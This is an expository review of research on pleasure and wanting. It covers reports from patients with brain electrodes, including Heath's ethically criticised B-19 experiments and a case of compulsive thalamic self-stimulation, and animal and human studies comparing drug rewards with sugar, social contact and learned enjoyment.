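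## Reports from patients with brain electrodes

People with electrodes in their brains can describe what electrical stimulation feels like, which rats cannot do. Surgeons implant electrodes to treat or investigate illness, so the descriptions come mostly from people with epilepsy, chronic pain, Parkinson's disease or a psychiatric disorder. Some come from research that ethics committees would not approve today.

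### Heath's first self-stimulating patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in patients in 1950. Most came from the back wards of state mental hospitals. He was particularly interested in the septal region, which Olds and Milner's rats persistently pressed a lever to stimulate. In 1963 he published *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a study of two patients who could stimulate several parts of their own brains. He concluded that patients will stimulate themselves at a high rate "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response".

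Delgado (1969), in *Physical Control of the Mind*, describes two patients who are almost certainly the same men. One had narcolepsy, an illness that makes people fall asleep suddenly. For 17 weeks he had a small stimulator with a counter that recorded how often he chose each brain site, and he chose the septal region most. Pressing that button made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could not reach one and often became impatient and anxious. It also greatly relieved his narcolepsy. He may have pressed the button because it felt good, because he was trying to reach a climax, or because it kept him awake, and the counts do not show which. The other patient, who had epilepsy, also enjoyed septal stimulation, which often gave him sexual thoughts.

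In the same year, Heath's group published an experiment in *Science* on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. According to Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"*, the researchers labelled the electrodes "rewarding" or "aversive", gave the man a lever and a button, and kept changing which electrode each one switched on. The *Science* article called him "clearly nonnormal" and never stated that he had consented or knew what the experiment was for. Koivuniemi and Otto consider this an obvious case of mind control, which they define as deliberately changing someone's behaviour by stimulating the brain without consent. The missing consent also weakens the evidence, because a patient who doesn't know why he has a button may press it to please his doctors.

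### Patient B-19

Heath's best-known patient, identified in the literature only as B-19, was a 24-year-old man with a history of epilepsy, depression and drug abuse. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, he was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, so it is doubtful that he was fully free to refuse.

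B-19 was gay, which American psychiatrists then classified as a disorder, and Heath wanted to find out whether pleasurable stimulation could make him heterosexual. He stimulated B-19's septal region, showed him a heterosexual pornographic film, and later paid a prostitute $50 to have sex with him in the laboratory with the wires still attached. Heath reported that the treatment had worked and that B-19 later had a ten-month affair with a married woman. A later review of Heath's work casts doubt on this.

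When B-19 controlled the button himself, he pressed it 1,200 times in one three-hour session, and 1,500 and 900 times on two other occasions. He protested each time the researchers took it away. Heath wrote that B-19 reported "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth", along with sexual arousal and a compulsion to masturbate. Moan and Heath (1972) wrote in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* that he also reported euphoria, relaxation and confidence.

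These descriptions come from researchers who hoped to use the pleasure as a treatment. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein, who had worked with Berridge on rats' facial reactions, accused Heath of working without controls and of "reading what he wanted into the data". Heath long faced little outside pressure to be more careful. *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000) found that almost all published accounts of the work were admiring for nearly twenty years, until sharp public criticism began in the early 1970s. Heath's own statements are not always reliable either. The Independent's *The man who fried gay people’s brains* reports that he tested a "brainwashing" drug on a prisoner for the CIA and denied it for decades.

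### A woman with a thalamic electrode

The strongest case of compulsive self-stimulation in a human came from ordinary medical treatment. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in a nucleus of her right thalamus that relays touch and other bodily sensations. Surgeons had implanted the electrode to relieve chronic pain, and she controlled the strength of the current with a dial.

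Soon after the operation she noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* quotes the case report at length. The sensations were strongest when she left the current on at 75 per cent of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength. These bursts never brought her to orgasm. At maximum strength she had several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. At worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and personal hygiene. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to increase the current. Sometimes she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. Over the last two years she also had frequent attacks of anxiety and was almost completely inactive.

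When Portenoy and colleagues examined her during stimulation, her pupils widened, the left side of her body became weak and lost feeling, and her verbal abilities declined, though her spatial abilities improved. Her levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose. Her brain used more glucose in both hemispheres, although the electrode was on only one side. The effects were so widespread that it is hard to say which of them she was seeking when she turned the dial. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation.

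### Berridge and Kringelbach's reinterpretation

Berridge and Kringelbach (2008), in *Affective neuroscience of pleasure*, argue that most of the famous electrodes probably produced wanting without much liking, as the current did in Berridge and Valenstein's rats. Textbooks often cite cases like B-19's as proof that an electrode can produce intense pleasure. In Berridge and Kringelbach's account, the current made whatever the patient noticed more attractive, especially the button and pressing it. A patient in this state might well say that life suddenly seemed more desirable. He could also want to press the button again without enjoying it, or even expecting to.

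Berridge and Kringelbach point out that nobody ever quoted B-19 as saying the current felt nice. The stimulation did not bring him to orgasm, and it never replaced sex but made him want more sex. Portenoy's patient described an "undercurrent of anxiety" and a thirst so extreme that she drank large amounts throughout a session in the clinic. They find no evidence in her case of a distinct sensation of pleasure.

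Some of this is less persuasive than it first appears. Berridge and Kringelbach themselves quote Heath's statement that the electrode caused feelings of pleasure, and Heath may have been summarising what B-19 told him. Orgasm is also too high a standard, since a massage is pleasant and doesn't usually cause one. The woman's case report, as quoted by Mind Hacks, calls her erotic sensations a "pleasurable response". Even her pleas to have the stimulator taken away are compatible with pleasure, since people sometimes ask their families to hide chocolate because they like it too much.

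Reports of sexual arousal are particularly poor evidence for telling pleasure from wanting, because arousal is normally pleasant and is also a state of wanting more. Still, wanting seems to explain better than pleasure how much these patients stimulated themselves. The woman's days at the dial were full of anxiety, thirst and physical symptoms, and nothing she reported suggests a pleasure great enough to make up for them.

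Berridge and Kringelbach accept that some electrodes may cause real pleasure. These are hard to recognise, because a patient who says he feels "good", warm or alert could be describing wanting rather than pleasure. A patient who enjoyed the stimulation and then had no wish for more would be clearer evidence.

### Pleasure without craving

Delgado reports a few such cases from a group of 65 patients with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease. The patients had 643 electrode contacts between them, mostly towards the front of the brain, and the researchers classified what happened when they stimulated each one.

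| Response to stimulation | Contacts |
|---|---|
| Relaxed, at ease, sometimes a little sleepy | 360 |
| Definitely good mood, smiling, sometimes wanting more | 31 |
| Euphoria beyond normal limits, laughing, wanting more | 8 |
| Sometimes pleasant, sometimes unpleasant | 38 |
| Enjoyment, then complete satisfaction | 3 |
| Anxiety, sadness, fear or other unpleasant reactions | About 200 |

At the three contacts in the fifth row, patients enjoyed the stimulation and then did not want any more for a while. This looks like liking followed by satisfaction, which a theory based on wanting alone doesn't explain. The current also doesn't seem to have made the world more enticing to the relaxed and sleepy patients in the first row. The strong euphoria and desire for more that most people associate with pleasure electrodes occurred at only 8 contacts, or about 1 in 80.

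Patients reported fear and sadness at nearly a third of the electrode contacts, which is unlikely if they only wanted to please their doctors. Some may still have relaxed just because a doctor was paying attention to them.

Delgado's own best evidence comes from an 11-year-old boy with severe epilepsy. During a recorded interview, the researchers stimulated different points in his brain for five seconds at a time, in an order fixed beforehand. The boy had been silent for five minutes when they first stimulated one point on the surface of his left temporal lobe. He then told the interviewer, "You can keep me here longer when you give me these," and added, "I like those." He said he felt good after 8 of the 16 stimulations of this point, and never during the 22 minutes when the researchers stimulated other points. The fixed order and the comparison with other points make suggestion an unlikely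 explanation. The boy's own words are also hard to read as a report of wanting alone, because he said he liked the stimulations.

In another patient with epilepsy, Delgado and two colleagues stimulated the caudate nucleus, a part of the striatum. According to the description quoted by Koivuniemi and Otto, the man was usually reserved and worried about his illness, but within 30 seconds he became talkative and friendly, then joked and sang loudly in a flamenco style for about two minutes. His euphoria lasted about ten minutes. The same thing happened in three sessions, and stimulating other areas did not produce it. Koivuniemi and Otto object that after the first time the researchers knew what would happen, yet recorded no consent to the repetitions.

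### Laughter, euphoria and ecstasy in recent patients

Deep brain stimulation is now a standard treatment for some movement disorders. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a 2025 review, describes the usual setup, in which a pulse generator below the collarbone sends current to electrodes in the brain. American regulators approved the treatment for tremor in 1997 and for Parkinson's disease in 2002. Specialists adjust the current and watch for side effects, so they learn about changes in mood even in patients who never press a button.

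Stimulating the subthalamic nucleus, a common target in Parkinson's disease, has made some patients laugh and others cry. According to *Affect before diagnosis*, a 2026 review, the patients who laughed reported genuine mirth, but the patients who cried did not feel sad. This difference is evidence against the idea that the first group merely inferred their amusement from their own laughter, because the second group should then have inferred sadness from their crying.

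The crying patients also show that an expression can occur without the usual feeling. This matters in treating obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD), where some doctors use a patient's smile as a sign of a good stimulation setting. *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* (2023) warns that the current may move the facial muscles directly. About two thirds of electrode contacts have no noticeable effect on mood or smiling.

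Some OCD patients develop hypomania, a state of raised mood and energy that is milder than mania, during deep brain stimulation. *Predictors of deep brain stimulation response in patients with obsessive compulsive disorder*, a 2026 review of 35 studies, lists it in 4 of 8 patients in one trial and 3 of 8 in another. In a third trial, with six patients, two became hypomanic within hours when doctors stimulated the subthalamic nucleus, two when they stimulated a site near the accumbens, and three when they stimulated both. Adjusting the current ended these episodes. Hypomanic people usually feel good and pursue their goals with unusual energy, so the diagnosis does not separate liking from wanting. It is also impossible to tell how common the effect is, because two of the larger studies in the review, with 12 patients each, gave no information about side effects.

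Stimulation can also make mood unstable. *Mood Lability Induced by Pallidal Deep Brain Stimulation* (Grimm, Gulberti and colleagues, 2025) describes this in a woman with involuntary facial movements and no history of psychiatric illness.

The best recent evidence for intense pleasure comes from the insula, a region of cortex folded deep into the side of the brain. *Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures* describes a 23-year-old woman whose seizures had begun with bliss since she was 12. When doctors stimulated the front of her right insula, she felt a "very pleasant funny sensation of floating and a sweet shiver" in her arms. No other electrode had this effect, and one in the amygdala made her anxious. But the feeling was identical to the start of her usual seizures, so the current may only have triggered a response that her epilepsy had already established.

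That explanation does not work for three patients described in June 2026 by Picard, Mulatti and colleagues, in *Induction of ecstatic phenomena via insular direct electrical stimulation*. The patients had epilepsy but no ecstatic seizures, yet stimulating the insula at 50 Hz produced ecstatic feelings. Picard and colleagues knew of only two earlier cases like this, and they found the new ones by searching the records of several hospitals. Five patients are enough to show that the effect exists, though it is evidently rare. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield had never produced joy or pleasure by stimulating the brain during surgery, and Delgado thought that this was still true of the cortex. These cases count against that view because the insula is part of the cortex.

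Nobody can yet predict from an electrode's position what a patient will feel. The woman with ecstatic seizures became anxious when doctors stimulated her amygdala, but one of Delgado's patients, a 30-year-old woman, found it pleasantly relaxing. Reported positions can also be vague. Berridge and Kringelbach place B-19's electrode in the "septum/accumbens region", which covers two structures that may do different things.

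### Pressing rates, bypass and harm

The number of times a person presses a button depends partly on how long the effect of each press lasts. B-19 pressed 1,200 times in three hours, or once every nine seconds. The euphoria of the man who sang lasted about ten minutes, so if he'd had a button, he could have stayed euphoric for three hours with about 18 presses. Judged by the number of presses, B-19's stimulation would seem more than sixty times as pleasant, and stimulation that completely satisfied a man with one press would seem the least pleasant.

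All these patients support the charge of bypass, since current in the brain produced feelings that normally have other causes. The man who sang had no good news to celebrate, and the Parkinson's patients had heard no joke when they laughed. Portenoy's patient is a less clear case because her electrode was in a relay for bodily sensation. The current may have imitated signals from her body, and the rest of her brain may have responded as it would to a real touch. If so, the current bypassed her skin but not the usual route from sensation to pleasure.

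Her case is also the only one of these in which self-stimulation clearly did lasting harm. She injured her finger, neglected her family, and asked for help stopping, so the judgment that it was bad for her was partly her own. It is much less clear that the current itself harmed B-19. The wrong in his case was mainly that researchers recruited a man in custody and tried to change his sexuality.

Stimulation helped other patients. The man with narcolepsy stayed awake, and some people with severe depression improve with stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, the tract that rats press a lever most vigorously to stimulate. Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022), in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, suggest that this treatment may work by restoring the anticipation and pursuit of rewards. Depressed patients rate sweet drinks about as highly as other people do, so their enjoyment of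 tastes may not need restoring. However, long randomised trials have not yet shown a clear difference between real and sham stimulation.

If the treatment does work, it is a bypass that helps the patient, possibly by increasing wanting. Portenoy's patient may have fared differently partly because she controlled the current herself, whereas doctors changed the settings for the OCD patients when they became hypomanic.

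## Animal experiments comparing drugs with other rewards

A drug spreads through the blood to the whole brain and keeps acting until the body clears it, whereas an electrode acts on one part of the brain and only while the current is on. Animals will work for drugs as they do for food, so experimenters can compare the two rewards in the same animal or make it choose between them.

### How drugs reach the reward system

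Sugar raises dopamine by stimulating receptors on the tongue, which send a signal that probably passes through two relays in the brain stem before it reaches the dopamine neurons of the midbrain. Cocaine skips these steps, as Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) explain in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*. It slows the removal of dopamine that neurons have already released. Amphetamine does the same and also makes neurons release more dopamine.

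Opioids act less directly. They suppress midbrain neurons that normally inhibit dopamine neurons, so the dopamine neurons fire more. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) call this the traditional explanation and list several others. Opioids also act on the accumbens.

Drug effects start later than the effects of a taste and last much longer. One research group made a form of the opioid oxymorphone that stays inactive until light reaches it, and activated it in the midbrain with a flash lasting a fifth of a second. Dopamine in the accumbens began to rise within 3 seconds, reached 90 per cent of its peak within 10, and took several minutes to fall. A natural reward makes dopamine neurons fire faster for only about a fifth of a second. In Lenoir's laboratory, rats reacted visibly to intravenous cocaine about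 6 seconds after pressing a lever for it, but could start drinking a sweet solution in under 2 seconds.

Rats pause between doses of cocaine as if sated, but the pause ends when the drug wears off, whether or not the rat's body has gained anything it needs. Lenoir and colleagues' rats waited about 4 minutes after a dose of 0.25 mg and about 17 minutes after 1.5 mg. Sugar, however, loses value as it collects in the gut. In *Multisystem regulation of reward and addiction*, Arias-Carrión, Ortega-Robles and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast more generally, arguing that dopamine responses to natural rewards are brief and regulated by the body's needs, while responses to drugs are larger and last longer.

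No single figure can express how much more dopamine a drug releases than food does, though popular accounts often give one. Lenoir and colleagues compared 18 papers and found that cocaine raised dopamine in rats far more than sucrose or saccharin did, but the papers used different doses and concentrations. The result also depends on where dopamine is measured. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, morphine caused a fast, sharp rise in the inner part of the accumbens shell and a small, slow one in the outer part.

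The comparison also depends on how dopamine is measured. Microdialysis, a common technique, collects fluid from the brain over several minutes, so it measures an average level. Suppose a sip of sugar water raises dopamine to ten times its normal level for one second, while a drug doubles it for ten minutes. Over those ten minutes, the sip raises the average by 1.5 per cent and the drug raises it by 100 per cent, even though the sip produces a much higher peak.

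### The same neurons with food, water, cocaine and morphine

In *Drugs of abuse hijack a mesolimbic pathway that processes homeostatic need*, Tan, Browne and colleagues (2024) followed the same individual neurons in the accumbens of male mice as the animals received natural rewards and drugs. Earlier researchers had usually compared the two in different animals. The team used a small lens in the brain to observe a protein that glows when a neuron is active. Hungry or thirsty mice ate and drank, then received cocaine or morphine once a day for five days, and ate and drank again during withdrawal.

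Most neurons in the accumbens carry one of two dopamine receptors, D1 or D2. Only 5 of 111 D1 neurons (4.5 per cent) responded to cocaine but not to food or water, and 5 of 85 (5.9 per cent) responded to morphine alone. The overlap between responses to drugs and responses to food or water was smaller among D2 neurons. Morphine activated 75 D2 neurons that also responded to food or water and 41 that did not. Cocaine activated few D2 neurons, and their overlap with those activated by food or water was not statistically significant.

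The drugs also had stronger effects than food and water. D1 neurons that responded to food, water and cocaine responded most to cocaine. Some responded more with each day of cocaine, although the same laboratory had found that responses to food and water stay the same when mice eat and drink repeatedly. Both drugs make mice run about, and accumbens neurons take part in movement, so Tan and colleagues separated the neurons whose activity tracked running from the rest. Cocaine synchronized mainly the D1 neurons whose activity did not track running.

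This is good evidence that drugs and natural rewards act on much of the same circuit, but it does not show that they produce the same pattern of activity in it. The D2 results suggest that even cocaine and morphine produce rather different patterns.

After a single dose of morphine or cocaine, fasted mice ate less during the first half hour with food, and morphine kept their intake down for four hours. Mice given either drug every day ate less, drank less and lost weight compared with mice given salt water. During withdrawal, they still consumed less than the salt-water group after a night without food or water. Withdrawal from morphine also reduced their preference for sucrose, but withdrawal from cocaine did not.

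When Tan and colleagues silenced neurons in the accumbens, the drugs no longer reduced eating and drinking. Silencing the same region in mice that had not been given drugs did not change how much they ate or drank, so the silencing had not simply made the mice hungrier.

To find a molecule that might explain the effect, Tan and colleagues mapped which brain regions became active after repeated doses and compared the map with published maps of where each gene is active. The gene *Rheb*, which switches on the mTOR signalling pathway inside cells, matched the pattern for both drugs particularly well. When they disabled *Rheb* in the accumbens by gene editing, cocaine and morphine did not reduce the mice's eating, drinking or weight. The experiment shows that *Rheb* helps drugs suppress eating and drinking, but it did not test whether disabling the gene makes mice want drugs less.

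The data from Tan and colleagues do not show drugs taking control of a mouse, as the word "hijack" in their title would imply. The experimenters injected the drugs, so no mouse worked for cocaine or gave up food to get it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this and add that animals may not strongly prefer drugs when they have a choice. They also write in the abstract that drugs "interfere with the fulfillment of innate needs", which the data support much better than "hijack".

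The results clearly support the claim of bypass, and a hungry mouse that eats too little is worse off. Misreport is harder to establish. The drugs might reduce eating by imitating the signals of a completed meal, which would falsely signal that the body has food. Switching on either D1 or D2 neurons with light made hungry mice eat less, but the mice sought out the place where light activated their D1 neurons and avoided the place where it activated their D2 neurons. Since mice can eat less in a state they seek or in one they avoid, reduced eating alone does not show that a drug feels to the mouse like a good meal.

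### Incentive-sensitization theory

Drugs might come to control behaviour without becoming more pleasant. In 1993 Robinson and Berridge proposed that repeated, intermittent drug use makes the dopamine system of some individuals more reactive, especially to cues for the drug, and that this change can last for years. In their theory, dopamine produces wanting but not liking, so these individuals want the drug more and more even if they like it no more than before, or even less.

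Researchers already knew in the 1980s that some effects of drugs grow with repeated use, which is called sensitization. Most also thought that dopamine caused pleasure. Robinson and Berridge recall in their review of the theory's first thirty years that, together, these ideas implied that people with an addiction should enjoy their drug more and could take less of it, which nobody believed. The theory resolved this problem by separating wanting a drug from liking it.

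The best-known evidence for the separation comes from rats that lost nearly all their dopamine but still licked their lips at sugar. Berridge and Robinson had destroyed only about 85 per cent of the dopamine in an earlier experiment, which drew criticism because the remaining 15 per cent might have been enough to keep sugar pleasant. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), they therefore injected a toxin where the fibres from two groups of dopamine neurons run close together, which destroyed almost all the dopamine in some rats.

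A colleague, Jane Stewart, had objected that the damage might have disconnected the face from the forebrain, so that a rat that felt no pleasure would still lick by reflex. Rats whose forebrain is disconnected from the brain stem do react to tastes, but their reactions no longer change with experience. The rats without dopamine could still learn to gape at a sweet taste, which is evidence against her objection. Diazepam, a sedative that makes food more palatable to rats, also increased these rats' signs of liking, as it does in healthy animals.

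An experiment at the University of Michigan used amphetamine to test whether extra dopamine could still make sugar more pleasant. Rats first learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. In separate sessions, when they could not press the lever, a light came on for 30 seconds before free pellets arrived. The experimenters then injected amphetamine into the accumbens shell and occasionally turned the light on while the rats had access to the lever.

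The rats received no pellets during this test, and pressing did not turn on the light, so neither could reward them for pressing. They pressed more when the light came on, and amphetamine made this increase larger. Pressing on a second lever, which had never produced sucrose, did not increase in the same way, so the drug had not merely made the rats restless.

Other rats received the same doses of amphetamine before researchers infused a bittersweet solution into their mouths. The solution normally produces some signs of liking and some of disgust, so the response could shift in either direction. Amphetamine did not increase the signs of liking. Morphine injected into the same part of the accumbens does increase them, so the test can detect a change in liking.

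Together, the two experiments are strong evidence about the pleasure of tastes but weaker evidence about drug pleasure, because a rat has no standard facial expression when cocaine enters its blood. Berridge and Robinson list the euphoria that dopamine-raising drugs produce among the possible problems for their account.

Neither experiment tested sensitization, which requires repeated drug use. In an experiment that came closer, rats previously exposed to morphine released more dopamine in the core of the accumbens when they tasted something, but their facial reactions did not change. The theory predicts this, although the dopamine response grew for unpleasant tastes as well as pleasant ones.

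### The dispute over opioids

Most of the early evidence for the theory came from studies of cocaine and amphetamine, which raise dopamine directly. Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue that the theory also applies to opioids. Their critics include Badiani and colleagues, who hold that dopamine is crucial to animals' self-administration of stimulants but not of opioids. Nutt and colleagues think that dopamine has little or no role in opioid addiction.

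Nutt's group cites brain scans of people who had used heroin for about ten years. A 50 mg dose gave them a euphoric high but caused no detectable release of dopamine. This is consistent with Robinson and Berridge's view that dopamine does not cause pleasure. The finding that expecting heroin did not release dopamine either is harder for them to explain, since they think that cues and expectation trigger wanting through the dopamine system.

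They reply that the participants were taking methadone, a long-acting opioid, and were scanned 24 hours after a dose. In animals, tolerance and withdrawal often hide sensitization at this stage. In two other studies, on people who were not dependent on opioids, morphine and a synthetic opioid did release dopamine.

The morphine study found that binding of a radioactive tracer fell by only 8 to 9 per cent, which another group of critics calls very small. But the scans measure dopamine indirectly. The tracer competes with dopamine for receptors, so less of it binds when dopamine rises. In an earlier study with amphetamine, dopamine rose by about 44 per cent for every 1 per cent fall in binding. If the same ratio holds for morphine, dopamine rose by about 350 to 400 per cent. This is a fair answer to the criticism, but nobody has shown that the ratio applies to morphine.

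The evidence from animals is much better. Experimenters using several methods have found that morphine, heroin, oxycodone and fentanyl all raise dopamine in the accumbens. The results are less uniform when rats give themselves the drug. In one experiment with heroin, dopamine rose in 8 of 14 rats, rose then fell in 3, and fell then rose in 3, though at the highest dose it only rose. Some other experiments found no increase during heroin self-administration.

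Opioids can also sensitize the system. In one experiment, rats received morphine for ten days and then a small test dose after 3 or 30 days without it. At both times, they released more dopamine than rats with no previous exposure. Earlier doses of morphine also make rats quicker to prefer a place where they later receive morphine, amphetamine or cocaine, which suggests that the drugs sensitize a shared mechanism. This effect was absent one day after the last dose but present after 3, 10 and 21 days. The delay supports Robinson and Berridge's explanation of the scans.

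However, opioid reward does not always depend on dopamine. Mice that cannot make dopamine still come to prefer a place where they have received morphine, and in one study two dopamine-blocking drugs did not prevent this preference. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that these results are exceptions, since most experiments of this kind do implicate dopamine. Their theory is also compatible with people taking opioids for many reasons. It is meant to explain why some users develop urges that outlast withdrawal and persist when they sincerely want to quit.

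Badiani and colleagues also found that both people and rats prefer to take heroin at home and cocaine in more stimulating places. Robinson and Berridge accept this but reply that where someone prefers to take a drug does not explain why some users become compulsive. This seems right, but the finding shows that the two drugs are not interchangeable rewards. The evidence for opioid sensitization is now good in rats. It is still indirect in humans, because nobody has tested in people whether repeated opioid use increases the dopamine that a later dose releases.

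### Cocaine or saccharin

Lenoir and colleagues gave rats a choice between cocaine and saccharin, a calorie-free sweetener. One lever delivered 0.25 mg of cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day the rats first tried each lever twice, then made eight choices, ten minutes apart. They had free access to food and water in their home cages, so they were not forced to choose by hunger or thirst.

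The rats clearly preferred saccharin by the second day, and in the end 94 per cent of them preferred it. They kept trying the cocaine lever and preferred cocaine to plain water, which shows that they had learned the lever delivered something. Sucrose was as popular as saccharin, so saccharin's lack of calories does not explain the result.

Lenoir and colleagues then tried to reverse the preference. It did not reverse when they raised the dose of cocaine to 1.5 mg, half the amount that causes convulsions, or when they delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, which removed its advantage in speed. When both rewards required eight presses instead of two, the preference for saccharin grew. Eleven other rats first had cocaine for six hours a day until their daily intake more than tripled, from about 7 mg to 26 mg. They also came to prefer saccharin.

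The preference for saccharin is hard to explain if each dose of cocaine adds an error that expectation cannot cancel, since repeated doses should have pushed cocaine's value very high. It is also a problem for theories that equate a reward's value with the amount of dopamine it releases, because cocaine releases more than saccharin. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that sweetness may produce a stronger opioid signal, or that cocaine also causes stress. New rats took an average of 48 seconds to try the cocaine lever and only 6 to try the saccharin lever, which could reflect stress. But rats with long experience of cocaine were not reliably slower to try the cocaine lever and still chose saccharin, so stress is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

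Later experiments found more variation. In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, 16 of 184 rats (about 9 per cent) preferred cocaine. *Probing the decision-making mechanisms underlying choice between drug and nondrug rewards* analyses 151 rats, of which 109 (72 per cent) preferred saccharin, 23 were indifferent and 19 (13 per cent) preferred cocaine. A minority of this size matters because only a minority of people who use drugs become addicted.

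The preference also depends on how many presses each reward requires. Nowak, Estes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations*, kept the requirement for cocaine at 3 presses but raised the requirement for a sucrose pellet from 1 press to 50 over 21 trials. Rats mostly chose sucrose early in the session and cocaine later. They also took more cocaine when the dose was higher. We therefore cannot tell from a rat's preference at equal requirements what it will choose when one reward becomes harder to get.

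Lenoir and colleagues used only male rats. In Nowak's experiment, males and females made similar choices at first, but only the males shifted towards sucrose after 24 hours without food, when the cocaine lever stopped delivering cocaine, or when a burst of unpleasant noise accompanied each dose. Results from males may therefore overstate how readily rats in general give up a drug.

Experiments that measure effort can rank rewards differently from experiments that offer a choice. *Sugar addiction*, a 2016 review, concludes from tests of how hard rats will work that they appear less motivated to get sucrose than cocaine or heroin. But cocaine makes rats more active, so a rat that has just taken some may press the lever more for that reason alone. A rat with only one lever also gives up little by pressing it. Choice tests avoid this second problem because a rat that takes one reward loses the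 other.

Lenoir and colleagues acknowledge that most monkeys in earlier experiments preferred high doses of cocaine to dry food, even while losing a lot of weight. They point out that the food was usually not very sweet, and that in some experiments it required ten times as much effort as the drug. But in one study with equal effort, every monkey preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a 1 g sucrose pellet. These monkeys may have chosen differently from rats because primates are more susceptible to cocaine, or because a dry pellet is less attractive than a sweet drink.

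### Drugs or company

Marco Venniro and his colleagues used another rat's company, rather than sugar, as the alternative to a drug in *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018). One lever delivered heroin or methamphetamine, and the other opened a door to a companion. NIDA, the American drug research institute that ran the study, reported in *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019) that the rats chose to open the door more than 90 per cent of the time, including rats that had taken methamphetamine for many days and showed behaviour resembling addiction. Delaying the social contact or punishing the rats for choosing it weakened this preference.

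The experimenters also tested how strongly the rats sought methamphetamine after they had stopped taking it. Some rats had stopped because they chose company, and others because the experimenters took the drug away. The table shows roughly how many times the rats pressed the drug lever in a half-hour test.

| Group | Day 1 | Day 15 | Day 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug withheld, females | 25 | 38 | 38 |
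| Drug withheld, males | 15 | 35 | 32 |
| Chose company, females | 19 | 20 | 27 |
| Chose company, males | 20 | 21 | 25 |

Drug seeking rose significantly when the experimenters withheld the drug, but not when the rats had chosen company instead. An alternative reward therefore seems to keep wanting from growing later, and may not just occupy a rat's time.

Drug and social rewards may compete in dopamine neurons. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* reports that rats learned to work for contact with young rats. They also worked for artificial reactivation of the neurons that had responded to this contact. Artificial stimulation can therefore be rewarding when it reproduces neural activity that social contact originally caused.

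In *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, however, rats preferred alcohol to another rat and did not reliably prefer company even to water. In the first session, rats that lived alone chose company 79 per cent of the time if their partner lived in a group, but only 40 per cent if the partner also lived alone. For rats that lived in groups, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent. Venniro's rats preferred company however they were housed, but *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* explains that their partners were former cage mates. Familiarity might account for some of the difference, as might the drug or the strain of rat.

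### Whether drugs overpower other rewards

These experiments show that drugs don't always overpower natural rewards. Most rats chose a sweet drink over cocaine, and in Venniro's experiment they chose company over heroin. But some animals did prefer drugs. Rats chose the drug when sugar took more effort to get, a minority chose it even when the effort was equal, and monkeys chose it in some experiments.

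Saccharin is an odd example of a natural reward because it has no calories. A rat that chooses it over cocaine gives up a drug that acts directly on the brain's reward system for a taste that falsely signals calories. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that very sweet drinks may be abnormally strong rewards because mammals evolved where sugar was scarce. Choices of sucrose or social contact over drugs are therefore better evidence that animals can prefer something they need to a drug.

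The results are also some evidence against incentive-sensitization theory. Lenoir's rats became more sensitive to the stimulant effects of cocaine within five days but continued to prefer saccharin. Robinson and Berridge can reply that only vulnerable individuals develop excessive wanting, and that drug cues trigger it in bursts. One good test would be to identify the most sensitized rats in advance and check whether they are the ones that later choose the drug.

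Venniro warns that people's social lives are far more complicated than rats'. The choice is also easier for a rat, because the door opens as soon as it earns access. Friendship and work usually take longer to become rewarding, and delay was one factor that made rats less willing to choose company over a drug.

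## Human studies of drug pleasure, craving and expectation

Rats can show that they prefer saccharin to cocaine, but only people can report whether they enjoyed the drug. Their reports depend partly on what they have learned about the drug and what they believe they have taken. Some of the human evidence suggests that learning affects the pleasure itself, as well as attaching it to needles, smells and places afterwards.

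### Learning to enjoy marijuana

The sociologist Howard Becker (1953), in *Becoming a Marihuana User*, argued from fifty interviews that people have to learn to get pleasure from marijuana. They first learn to hold the smoke in their lungs long enough to absorb an effective dose, then to notice the effects and connect them with the drug, and finally to enjoy those effects.

Many beginners did not realise they were high. One realised it only when his friends laughed at how much he was eating. Another asked a friend what he should be feeling. The friend told him to sit on a bar stool and let his feet hang, and he then noticed that they were very cold. A musician thought his first experience had been like being mildly drunk. The second time, he and his band played a single tune for almost two hours without noticing, and the others explained that the drug changes people's sense of time. He then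 decided that he must have been high the first time too.

Enjoying marijuana could take even longer. It made people dizzy and thirsty, and some beginners thought they were going insane. More experienced users reassured them, taught them to smoke less, and pointed out the more pleasant effects. When one frightened newcomer said she felt half in and half out of the room, an older user said he would give anything to get that high himself. Becker called the taste for these sensations "socially acquired", like a taste for oysters or dry martinis.

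Of Becker's three steps, only the third implies that learning changes the pleasure itself. The first concerns only the dose, and the second could mean that the pleasure was there all along and the beginner had not noticed it. The evidence for the third step is the weakest, because people who came to enjoy marijuana may also have changed how much they smoked. One man fainted after smoking and gave up the drug for three years. When he started again, he took just a few puffs at a time, so he may have been enjoying milder sensations than the ones that had terrified him.

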